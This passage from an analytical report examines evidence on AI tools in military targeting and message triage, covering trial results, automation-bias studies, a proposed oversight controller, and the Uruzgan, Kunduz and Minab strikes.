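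Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a Space Force officer who took part, gave a more cautious account in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said the software produced ten options where the operators produced three, a much smaller ratio than the official 30 to 1. Some of the software's options were not viable. For example, it might recommend a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for clouds. He expected a person would have to check the results for the foreseeable future.

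In DASH 3, crews and AI tools had to produce complete plans, such as how to strike a distant target or move aircraft away from a damaged base. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best tool's plans were valid 97% of the time and the crews' plans 48%. This compares the best tool with typical human performance, so using the average tool or the best crew might give a different result.

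Col. John Ohlund, who led the experiments, gives other reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately gave the crews unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant had only two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and the best tools retained details that people forgot. The company behind the 97% result had also cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the written guidance into a form its software could use.

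The result still has some meaning, because crews in a real war would also face stress and unfamiliar problems, and a tool that retains every page of a briefing would help them. But messages in a real war don't arrive cleaned up, and the organizers had to simulate the effects of weather by hand. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. He added that planning a course of action is one of 13 steps toward a plan that forces can carry out.

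The Air Force has since moved to a larger experiment format called MASH. Ohlund said early trends from the first MASH experiment, in May 2026, showed significantly faster decisions, but his team was still analyzing the data (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*).

### Can 20 people do the work of 2,000?

The best-known claim about AI in targeting is that the Maven Smart System let about 20 people do work that took 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop Maven through the Scarlet Dragon exercises.

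Probasco writes, more cautiously than popular accounts, that the corps had "demonstrated an ability to match the performance" of the 2003 cell for urgent targets, which is widely considered the most efficient in US history. The corps did this with roughly 20 people in its cell, whereas the 2003 cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff. The study draws on interviews with people who worked on or used Maven, and on a visit to one development exercise. It doesn't define performance, which could mean the number of targets, the time spent on each or something else. It also gives no source for the two staffing numbers.

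Later publications have repeated the claim more strongly. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, write that 20 people in 2022 "accomplished targeting work that had required 2,000 personnel". They cite the 2024 study and use the ratio as a benchmark for what AI could do in ammunition supply and air planning. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington research center CSIS, quotes the original passage but dates the result to exercises in 2023 and 2024. All these versions come from one paragraph, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

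The comparison itself has several problems:

- The 2003 cell worked in a war, with real enemies and civilians. Scarlet Dragon exercises begin with simulations and end with live rounds fired at practice targets.
- The 20 people are those inside the cell. The 2,000 may include people outside it who supplied intelligence and other support. At least 21 companies helped develop Maven, and their staff don't appear in the 20.
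- Satellites, networks and ordinary software improved greatly in the two decades between the cells, so AI can't take credit for the whole difference.

Much of Maven's benefit probably comes from having the data in one place. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded the project, told an interviewer that before such systems, staff spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analyzing it. Better data sharing could have solved much of that problem without AI.

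The claim does support the weaker conclusion that a small cell using Maven can run the whole targeting process in an exercise. To find out how many people the software replaces, the Army could give the same scenario to two similar teams, one with Maven and one without, and compare their speed and mistakes.

Maven also needed a lot of adjustment. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the corps' first experiment with it, in August 2020, did not go especially well. Soldiers once noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. US forces have since used Maven in the war in Iran.

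Army leaders hope that units using Maven will eventually make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour about which targets to strike or dismiss. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

### Which trials counted mistakes?

| Trial | Published result on speed or staffing | Published result on mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Ivy Sting | Faster, no figure | None |
| Lightning Surge | Faster, no figure | None |
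| Project Convergence-Capstone 6 | More targets in less time, no figure | None |
| Chariot Forge (vendor's claim) | Up to 21 times the throughput | None |
| CamoGPT | Plans in under five minutes | Weaknesses described, not counted |
| Claude at the staff college | None | One disagreement over weight, not resolved |
| DASH 2 | About 8 seconds against 16 minutes | 70% of one tool's recommendations valid |
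| DASH 3 | Under a minute against 19 | 97% valid for the best tool, 48% for people |
| Maven | About 20 staff against 2,000 | None |

Only the DASH experiments gave figures for quality, and those figures cover only the options the software produced. A tool could score 97% and still leave out the best plan every time. Likewise, checking only the top of a triage list would miss any urgent messages ranked further down.

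Some of these trials could have measured misses with little extra work. At Ivy Sting 2, the division was using old vehicles on its own range, so it could have mapped every vehicle in the drone's view and counted how many the model failed to mark. Organizers could test message triage the same way by writing 50 urgent messages before an exercise, mixing them into the ordinary traffic and recording how long each waited before a person read it.

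## Do human reviewers catch the system's mistakes under time pressure?

An officer can reject a bad recommendation that appears on the screen, but can't catch the mistake when the software ranks an important message too low for anyone to open. Project Shrike, which the Pennsylvania National Guard demonstrated in July 2025, has a typical accept-or-reject interface. *AI, Drones Help Pennsylvania Guard Soldiers Speed Up Artillery Missions* (Mueller, 2025) reports that the software searches live drone video, highlights targets and recommends firing solutions, and a soldier accepts or rejects each one. The battalion's commander says this reduces a call for fire to seconds. A soldier can reject a farm tractor that the software highlights by mistake, but if it misses a rocket launcher, the soldier has to notice the launcher in the video.

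Mueller gives no figures on errors or on how carefully soldiers check. Counting how often soldiers reject recommendations wouldn't be enough to measure either, because a soldier who accepts every recommendation may have excellent software or may have stopped checking.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or its lack of output, when other available information contradicts it. People make an error of commission when they act on the machine's wrong advice, and an error of omission when they fail to act because it raised no alert. Errors of omission are the main danger in triage, but most experiments measure errors of commission. Public tests on staff reviewing ranked military messages are lacking, so the evidence here comes from laboratory tasks, emergency dispatch and a simulated search for undersea threats.

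### How often people follow wrong advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person saw ten pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then suggested an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change theirs.

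People switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least AI background, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Moderate familiarity with AI may therefore make people more willing to follow it, although the survey can't show that familiarity was the cause.

Some of the advice was right, so the 23% isn't an error rate. The participants also had good reason to take advice, because they were poor at the task. They averaged 53% in the practice rounds, which had no time limit, and guessing would have given 50%.

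In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8% for cadets and 18% for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and AI background.

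This is encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that the academy's training was responsible for the difference. The surveys took place three years apart, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed theirs.

The paper also reports that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of trials. These figures are probably too high. The paper says it counted only disagreements with the AI, but its 516 cadet trials are close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% = 519). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and had no reason to switch.

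The experiment could not measure errors of omission, as Kahn and colleagues point out. Participants always made their own identification first, and in rounds without advice they had no chance to revise it.

People followed bad advice much more often in Holbrook, Holman and colleagues' *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each. Each image had a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot then gave its own answer, which disagreed with theirs at random half the time, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

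| Participants | Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | Accuracy before the robot's advice | Accuracy after it disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 undergraduates | 58.3% | 72.1% | 53.8% |
| 423 online volunteers | 67.3% | 65.0% | 41.3% |

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. A humanlike appearance made little difference, since online volunteers still changed their answers 65% of the time when a plain machine gave advice in a text box. A label on a command-post screen could plausibly sway reviewers in a similar way.

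Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not model real military procedure. Participants also couldn't check the evidence, because the symbol had disappeared. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could compare the plane with a guide. The two studies count trials differently, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that reviewers need access to the evidence as well as the authority to overrule the system.

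Wrong suggestions can also mislead experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a test in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

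The type of advice may also affect how readily reviewers question it. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often questioned a robot's moral understanding. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Reviewers may not be as skeptical of a label such as "routine", because it looks like a technical result.

### When dispatchers ignored correct alerts

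The best evidence from real work points to the opposite problem. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software that monitored emergency calls in Copenhagen and estimated every second whether the patient was in cardiac arrest. When it detected a likely arrest, the dispatcher was assigned at random to see the alert or not.

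The researchers randomized 5,242 calls and analyzed the 654 that involved a confirmed cardiac arrest and met their other conditions. Dispatchers recognized 93.1% of the cardiac arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance (P = .15). Recognition took about 1.7 minutes on average with or without the alert.

The trial can't rule out a modest benefit. The researchers planned it to detect a gain of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognized 90.5% of these arrests, so a gain that large was impossible. Based on the published counts, the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of about two points to a gain of about seven.

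False alerts may explain why dispatchers made so little use of the software. Across all the calls it processed, it caught 85.0% of cardiac arrests and dispatchers caught 77.5%, but only 17.8% of its alerts were correct. If dispatchers had acted on every alert in the trial, they would have recognized 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on a full cardiac-arrest response, or about 28 extra responses for each additional arrest. A city might accept this, since it would have raised the total number of ambulances dispatched by only 2.7%, but a fires cell with a few launchers and no spare staff might not.

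The trial provides little evidence about omission. It included only calls in which the software detected a possible arrest, so the 15% of arrests that the software missed were excluded. Dispatchers also had no reason to be reassured by the absence of an alert, because the experiment hid about half of the alerts. Most importantly, a dispatcher answered every call, with or without an alert, whereas a low-ranked message can go unread.

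### Trained personnel after a night awake

The closest military study, on undersea threats, is *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025). It tested 36 active-duty personnel formally trained to search sonar images of the sea floor. The participants stayed awake for about 24 hours and did four searches. In three, software circled possible targets, and they accepted or rejected each circle.

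While still alert, participants found 79.4% of the main targets with the software and 78.7% without it, so the circles gave no measurable help. They accepted 21% to 27% of the false circles, depending on the session, and rejected 17% to 22% of the correct ones.

Fatigue did not reduce the share of targets found, which was 78.3% in the last session. But participants became worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Their score for this fell from 0.75 to 0.70, on a scale where 0.5 means confidence is no guide to accuracy and 1 means it is a perfect guide. A tired officer may therefore find as many problems as a rested one but be worse at judging which decisions need a second look.

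The study doesn't show that the software protected people from fatigue, because nobody did the late searches without it. Practice may also have offset tiredness. Participants had up to three hours for each search, so they faced far less time pressure than a counterfire team. The share of targets found combines those the software circled with those it missed, so the rate of omission is unclear.

### Who can stand in for a fires cell?

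| People tested | What resembles a fires cell | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Students and online volunteers | Quick decisions on incomplete information | No relevant experience and no real consequences |
| West Point cadets | Military education and a time limit | No staff experience, and pictures instead of messages |
| Radiologists | Expert judgment | Separate cases, and software that the researchers simulated |
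| Emergency dispatchers | Live speech, urgency and real consequences | Somebody answers every call |
| Trained undersea searchers | Military users, lack of sleep, accept-or-reject choices | Hours to search, and images instead of linked messages |

Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable stand-in for the military because low-ranking personnel would do this kind of identification, which requires no special expertise. Their later comparison with cadets weakens that argument, since the cadets followed wrong AI advice about half as often as the public did. Surveys of the public may therefore overstate how often officers would make this mistake on a simple task they can check.

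Officers may do worse on harder tasks. Whether a patrol report matters can depend on a message that arrived ten minutes earlier and is no longer on the screen. In that respect, reviewers are closer to the people in the drone simulation, who had to rely on memory. The stakes could instead help officers do better. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026), a set of face-matching experiments, suggests that people may agree with AI more readily when mistakes have no consequences.

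Studies of students and volunteers are useful for comparing how many mistakes different interfaces cause, because researchers can test hundreds of people cheaply, but they are much less useful for predicting how many mistakes a fires cell will make. Studies of dispatchers provide better evidence of how professionals treat frequent false alerts, but not of what happens to messages that nobody reads.

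### Showing the source and the software's confidence

The simplest remedy, suggested earlier for extracted fields, is to show the original message beside the summary, with the audio ready to replay. Experiments on related displays give this some support. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. Software recommended a vehicle and was right 75% of the time. When the screen also showed how the software had reached its recommendation, students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported a lower workload. In the group's earlier studies, however, explanations helped people accept right advice more than they helped them reject wrong advice.

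Giving reviewers information instead of recommendations seems less promising. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, found that extra information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested 35 trauma clinicians on 12 simulated patients under time limits. Clinicians made better decisions with an AI summary and a recommendation than with no AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. The summary alone did not significantly improve decisions, but the difference between the two kinds of support was not significant either. Neither slowed the clinicians down.

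A fires cell should probably keep the ranking and show the source with it. The source can help only with messages that somebody opens, so it reduces errors of commission much more than errors of omission.

Displaying the software's confidence had no overall benefit in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment. Students rejected more of the software's wrong advice when it was shown as "somewhat" instead of "highly" confident, but they also rejected more of its right advice. The paper also describes an older study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Regularly updated confidence information made the pilots less prone to automation bias, but a common strategy was to disagree with the advice whenever confidence was low, even though it was sometimes correct.

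The software's confidence scores may be more useful for routing messages than for display to reviewers. If the software labels a message as routine but the confidence score is low, it could send the message to a person without asking them to interpret a percentage.

### Reading a sample of the low-ranked messages

Reviewing low-ranked messages is a direct way to catch urgent ones that the software missed. Suppose the software puts 500 messages a day at the bottom of the queue and 10 of them are urgent. If staff read 50 at random, they will find one urgent message on an average day, and on about a third of days they will find none. At a minute per message, the review takes 50 minutes a day.

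Random sampling finds few of the urgent messages that the software ranks too low. It is mainly useful for measuring how often the software makes this mistake, which takes many days of results. Even if staff read 300 low-ranked messages and find nothing urgent, the true error rate could still be about 1%, or five missed messages a day.

A fires cell could find more mistakes by also checking the messages the system is most likely to get wrong, such as those that have poor audio, mention friendly troops or come from callers outside the artillery. It should still check a random sample, because targeted checks find only the kinds of mistake somebody has already thought of.

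Reviewers should rate the sampled messages before they see the software's ranking. In the face-matching experiments, performance dropped steeply when the AI's prediction was wrong. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites preliminary evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they make their own decision before seeing it.

In one experiment that Mastrianni and colleagues review, people under time pressure answered faster, with similar accuracy, when they saw the AI's advice before making an initial decision. Staff have time to make their own decision before seeing the advice for 50 messages a day, but doing so for the whole queue would take so long that it would defeat the purpose of triage.

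### Training and limits on workload

A short course on what AI can do may not be enough, because people with a moderate AI background switched their answers most often in the nine-country survey. Soldiers would probably learn more by practicing with the system's actual mistakes, including urgent messages that it ranked low. Radiologists with more experience reading mammograms were misled less by wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still dropped a lot.

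Soldiers' trust in the software also depends on what trainers tell them about it. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" as when told that testing was still under way. This greater trust is sensible if the description is accurate. But if the tests used clean scripted messages, the same description could make officers too confident that the software can handle messages from a noisy radio.

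Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A more accurate system can still leave fewer errors uncorrected, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose one system gets 10% of messages wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those errors, leaving 2% of messages wrong. If a better system gets 2% wrong and reviewers catch only 30% of those errors, 1.4% remain wrong. The improvement after review is much smaller than the systems' own error rates suggest.

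Limiting workload would give reviewers enough time to check each message. If a proper check takes a minute, one person can do 60 an hour. At 90 an hour, the reviewer has 40 seconds for each, and the checks may become a formality even though a person still approves every message. A fires cell could set a maximum rate in advance, and call in another reviewer or tell the commander when traffic exceeds it.

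Research on time pressure supports the general idea but doesn't show where to set the limit. In one study that Mastrianni and colleagues describe, participants saw an AI prediction first and were better at moving away from wrong predictions when they had more time. In another, participants made their own decision first, and extra time made them more willing to accept the AI's advice. Hurried people seem to stay with whichever answer came first, which in a ranked queue is usually the software's.

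Limits should also cover false alerts and working hours. The Copenhagen dispatchers received more than four false alerts for every correct one. The undersea study suggests giving difficult decisions during long shifts to someone rested, because tired people may not recognize which of their judgments are weak.

### A controller that decides when people must check

In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College propose varying the amount of human checking from one target to the next. They expect AI to detect thousands of possible targets in a large war, far more than analysts could inspect individually.

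One controller uses two numbers from 0 to 100: the AI's confidence in a detection and the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets with a dial. It rates each as low, moderate or high, then applies nine rules. If both are low, people check every step. If both are high, software does everything except the final validation and authorization, which a person always carries out.

The controller uses fuzzy logic, in which categories overlap, so a small change in risk tolerance or confidence doesn't cause a sudden jump in oversight. In the paper's example, a risk tolerance of 33 counts as half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 counts as half moderate and half high. Four rules apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each rule assigns a level of oversight from 0 (minimum) to 1 (maximum). If the four levels were 0.5, 0, 1 and 0.5, the average would be 0.5, which means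 moderate oversight. The controller chooses minimum oversight if the average is below 0.25 and maximum if it is above 0.75.

The proposal has the advantages of making the commander's choice explicit and directing people's time to doubtful cases. But the paper reports no experiment with the design, which works only if the AI's confidence is well calibrated. For example, detections with 95% confidence should be right about 95% of the time, so about 50 of every 1,000 would be wrong. If only 80% were right, 200 would be wrong, and a commander with a high risk tolerance would send all 200 to the final check with no earlier inspection.

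The usual way of producing these scores doesn't guarantee calibration. The paper's classifier uses a softmax function, which converts a neural network's raw scores into numbers that add up to 1. With three classes and raw scores *a*, *b* and *c*:

*confidence in the first class = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ + eᶜ)*

Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 94%. Doubling them to 8, 2 and 0 raises it to 99.7% without changing the order of the classes. The formula does not account for how often the classifier is right. Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers tend to make mistakes on inputs unlike their training data, such as partly hidden targets in winter when the training images showed exposed targets in summer. The controller might not notice these mistakes, because the confidence score can stay high.

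Applying the idea to messages would be even harder. A language model could correctly report, with high confidence, that Granite 21's transcript contains the grid 512 884 when the observer said 512 834. It could also correctly label a patrol's position report as routine, and a call for fire on the same grid could then arrive. In the police radio study described earlier, a standard confidence threshold removed almost none of the bad transcripts.

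The commander's dial could make this worse. The paper suggests that a commander might accept more risk when friendly troops are about to be overrun. That may be justified, but it would reduce checking when radio traffic is probably at its noisiest and shells are landing close to friendly positions.

The controller also has nothing to act on when the AI fails to detect a target. According to the paper, analysts must spot-check the sensor data for such misses without cues from the AI. For messages, this means sampling the bottom of the queue, including messages the software labeled routine with high confidence.

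Those samples could also test calibration. Staff could group past messages by confidence score and compare each group's score with the share of correct labels, separately for clear audio, noisy audio and different kinds of sender. If labels with 95% confidence were right 80% of the time on noisy radio, the controller should treat that score as 80% there. Until an army has such figures, letting the controller add human checks but not remove them would be safer.

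### Would tired people do better without the software?

People miss urgent messages too. In Copenhagen, dispatchers failed to recognize about 250 (22.5%) of the 1,110 cardiac arrests in the calls that the software processed. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (2025) reports that up to 25% of cardiac arrests outside hospitals go unrecognized in the first emergency call. The trained undersea searchers missed about a fifth of their targets when they were alert and working without software.

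Without triage software, an overloaded fires cell that reads messages in order of arrival may still leave an urgent one unread because it came late. This is a good argument against comparing the software with a perfect human team.

An army needs to measure how the staff and the software perform together, not just how accurate the software is alone. The Copenhagen software recognized more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, yet giving them its alerts produced no clear improvement.

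A randomized trial with working fires cells would settle the question. Each team would handle similar streams of messages, sometimes in order of arrival and sometimes ranked by the software. A third version could add the original audio and a sample of low-ranked messages, to test whether those remedies are worth the time they take. As suggested earlier for exercises, the organizers would plant urgent messages, including linked reports and messages the software is known to rank too low.

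The trial's main result should be the share of urgent messages that the team understood and acted on in time. Organizers should also record wrong approvals and count misses separately for each type of sender, since a better average could hide longer waits for untrained callers. They would need to run the trial in quiet and busy periods, with both rested teams and teams that had been awake all night.

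The trial would need about 200 urgent messages under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in missed urgent messages from 20% to 10%. If each session contained 20 urgent messages, each arrangement would need at least ten sessions, and probably more, because a team that is performing badly tends to miss several messages in a row.

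## How has critical information been lost in past strikes?

After a strike goes badly wrong, investigators can sometimes trace a warning from person to person and find where it stopped. The public record makes this possible, at least in part, for three US strikes: on a convoy in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in 2010, on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, and on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026. The evidence comes from military investigations, press reports and organizations that documented the attacks. None of the three was an artillery mission. Nobody has run the messages from these strikes through triage software, so any account of what it would have done is an inference.

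### Uruzgan: children near the vehicles

At 2:45 a.m. on February 21, 2010, three Chinook helicopters escorted by an AC-130 gunship left a US outpost in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020). US special forces and Afghan soldiers were tracking insurgents, and a drone spotted three vehicles on a main road about seven miles from the troops. The vehicles carried more than 30 civilians, but US forces mistook them for an insurgent convoy, as an official release on DVIDS acknowledges. US helicopters fired missiles at the vehicles and killed as many as 23 people, according to Article 36 (2022), a group that campaigns on the harm weapons cause.

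Information from the drone's camera had to pass through several people to reach the officer who ordered the strike. A crew in Nevada flew the Predator drone, and analysts at Hurlburt Field in Florida, called screeners, followed the vehicles. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) explains that an air controller with the ground unit or at a nearby command post relayed messages between drone crews and ground commanders.

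These people had more than a minute or two to decide. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, which draws on the investigation file, describes how the ground commander judged the distance too great and chose to wait. The air controller stressed that they needed positive identification before any strike. When the gunship left at 5:34 a.m., the Predator crew kept watching, and the team in Florida was adding staff. The main task was to find out who was in the vehicles.

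Maj. Gen. Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, reported that observers had seen two children close to the convoy. But the Predator crew's reports left the ground commander thinking that only armed insurgents were aboard. Stars and Stripes reported that, according to the published summary, the drone's operators "ignored or downplayed" signs of civilians. Intercepted communications described insurgents massing to attack, so the sighting of children contradicted what the soldiers expected.

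McHale blamed both the crew and the commanders' analysis of the situation, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*. In a statement, the US Air Force (2010) also cited problems with information exchange and differences in experience among the units involved.

Triage software on the ground commander's side would probably have made no difference, because it could have ranked only the crew's version of events. Software might have warned the commander if it had scanned the observers' own reports and forwarded any mention of children directly. Such software would be routing messages more than ranking them, and the commander might still have believed the crew.

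Software that merges reports about the same vehicles might also have hidden the sighting, by producing one entry that read "three vehicles, armed men", backed by several sources, and dropping the conflicting report. A safer merging rule would combine the locations but keep every mention of civilians visible.

### Kunduz: a hospital on the no-strike list

On October 3, 2015, an AC-130 gunship attacked a trauma center in Kunduz run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders), killing at least 30 people. US forces were supporting Afghan troops in the city, according to US Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*. The crew meant to hit a different building, which the Taliban had taken over. The hospital was on the US no-strike list.

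| Information | Who had it | Who lacked it | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's location and protected status | Staff with access to the no-strike list | The aircrew | The aircraft took off early, without a briefing |
| Updates after takeoff | Several headquarters | The aircrew | A communications system failed in flight |
| News that the hospital was under fire | MSF, and the US officials it contacted from about 2:19 a.m. | The Special Forces commander on the ground, until shortly before 2:38 | Officials relayed the news through several levels of command |

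The gunship that struck the Kunduz hospital had left 69 minutes early to help troops in an emergency. The troops didn't need it, so officials sent it to Kunduz instead. According to Connecticut Public (2015), the crew never received the standard briefing, which would have covered the hospital's location and the ban on striking it. The aircraft then lost the ability to send video, email or electronic messages. Investigators said the crew could not receive updates from headquarters either (*'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike*, 2016).

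The crew also had no access to the no-strike list during the flight, Mother Jones (2016) reported. The aircraft went off course, and the crew relied on a physical description of the target. Common Dreams (2015) reports that the intended building was 450 yards from the hospital. It quotes Stokes, an MSF official, as saying that the gunship hit the hospital because it was "the closest large building to an open field" and roughly matched the description.

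The calls for help are the part of the case closest to message triage. In the military's account, quoted by Texas Public Radio (2016), firing began at about 2:08 a.m., MSF staff started notifying US officials at about 2:19, and the Special Forces commander halted the strike at about 2:38. By that timeline, about 19 of the 30 minutes of firing came after the first call. MSF says the attack lasted more than an hour.

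The calls were clearly urgent, but according to the investigators, the people who received them didn't initially know who was firing on the hospital. The crew thought it was hitting a Taliban position, so its reports would not have mentioned a hospital. Someone had to connect the calls with those reports. The investigators judged that several US personnel took "inadequate" steps during those minutes. In a statement from Doctors Without Borders (MSF), Meinie Nicolai, president of MSF Belgium, called it "incomprehensible" that US forces had not called off the attack.

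Software could plausibly have made this connection sooner if it had received both the report of a hospital under fire and the report of a gunship firing at a building about 410 meters away. The invented merging rule described earlier joins reports within 500 meters and five minutes of each other. These two were close enough together, but the first call came 11 minutes after the firing began, so the rule would have joined them only if the software treated the strike as still in progress. If it had, and the commander had stopped the firing within five minutes of the first call, the strike would have ended by about 2:24.

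But MSF contacted "several U.S. government representatives", and software that reads only a command post's radio and chat would not have received those calls until somebody entered them. A rule that ranked unauthenticated senders last would have made the calls easy to miss. Triage also would not have fixed the missed briefing or the failed data link. It might have shortened the attack but probably wouldn't have prevented it.

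### Minab: an old entry on a target list

On February 28, 2026, at least two missiles hit the Shajara Tayyiba elementary school in Minab and a pharmacy next to it. It was the first day of Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian harm in war, has identified at least 157 people killed, including 123 children, none older than 13. In April, an Iranian prosecutor gave a final count of 156, down from the 168 officials had reported earlier.

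The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Munitions experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. People who spoke to Cohen for *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* said that within a week, the first two stages of the military's own damage assessment indicated US responsibility. According to a New York Times report cited by Airwars, the preliminary inquiry found that officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the campaign, had set the target's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

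The school building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that a wall separating it from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. By 2026, the school had been online for years, with photographs of pupils on its website, and its playground markings were visible in satellite images. Anyone who looked up the site could therefore have learned that it was a school.

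Journalists have reported that some warnings were overlooked and others were bypassed. The Decoder, relaying a Los Angeles Times report, says an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike, but others missed the analyst's note and the military's systems didn't share data with each other. Cohen's sources say targeting databases contained warnings that the intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. They say senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. According to Common Dreams, officials received messages that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted".

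Both accounts may be true, because one concerns a note about a single site and the other warnings about many more targets. But they suggest different remedies. Better software might bring an overlooked note to someone's attention, but when commanders have already seen a warning and set it aside, there needs to be a rule that stops the strike until somebody checks.

### What remains disputed about Minab

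The US government had not formally accepted responsibility by October 8, 2026, when Airwars last updated its assessment. President Trump said Iran was probably responsible. He later said old intelligence or a US mistake might be the cause, but added, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report."

Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the strike on the school "correlated" with a US strike, but he did not say that US forces had hit the school by mistake. The Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026) reported that he also described the school as being on an "active IRGC cruise missile base". The satellite evidence of a wall contradicts the idea that the school was still part of the base, though it doesn't rule out military activity next door. Just Security notes that the same block contains buildings used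 by the Revolutionary Guard's navy.

An officer from outside Central Command investigated the strike and submitted findings in April. Three months later, Central Command was still holding them, and the Pentagon had not ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources call this omission unprecedented for such a prominent strike. A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the delay arose because failures going back years had to be examined.

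### What was AI doing in the campaign?

US commanders have said they used AI in Epic Fury. In a video statement in March 2026, Cooper said "advanced AI tools" helped US forces sift large amounts of data in seconds so that leaders could "cut through the noise". He added that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to a report carried by Newswav. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the Maven Smart System helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them.

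Maven included Anthropic's Claude model. According to Air Force Times, Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The same article, citing The Washington Post, reports that the software generated "hundreds" of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours and helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets. The Decoder instead reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Both accounts may come from the same reporting, and AI may have suggested far fewer targets than US forces struck.

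A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but reviewers could have had longer to check the school because many people can work at once and planners can prepare targets long before a war. If a proper recheck took an hour, 50 analysts could have rechecked all 1,000 targets in 20 hours.

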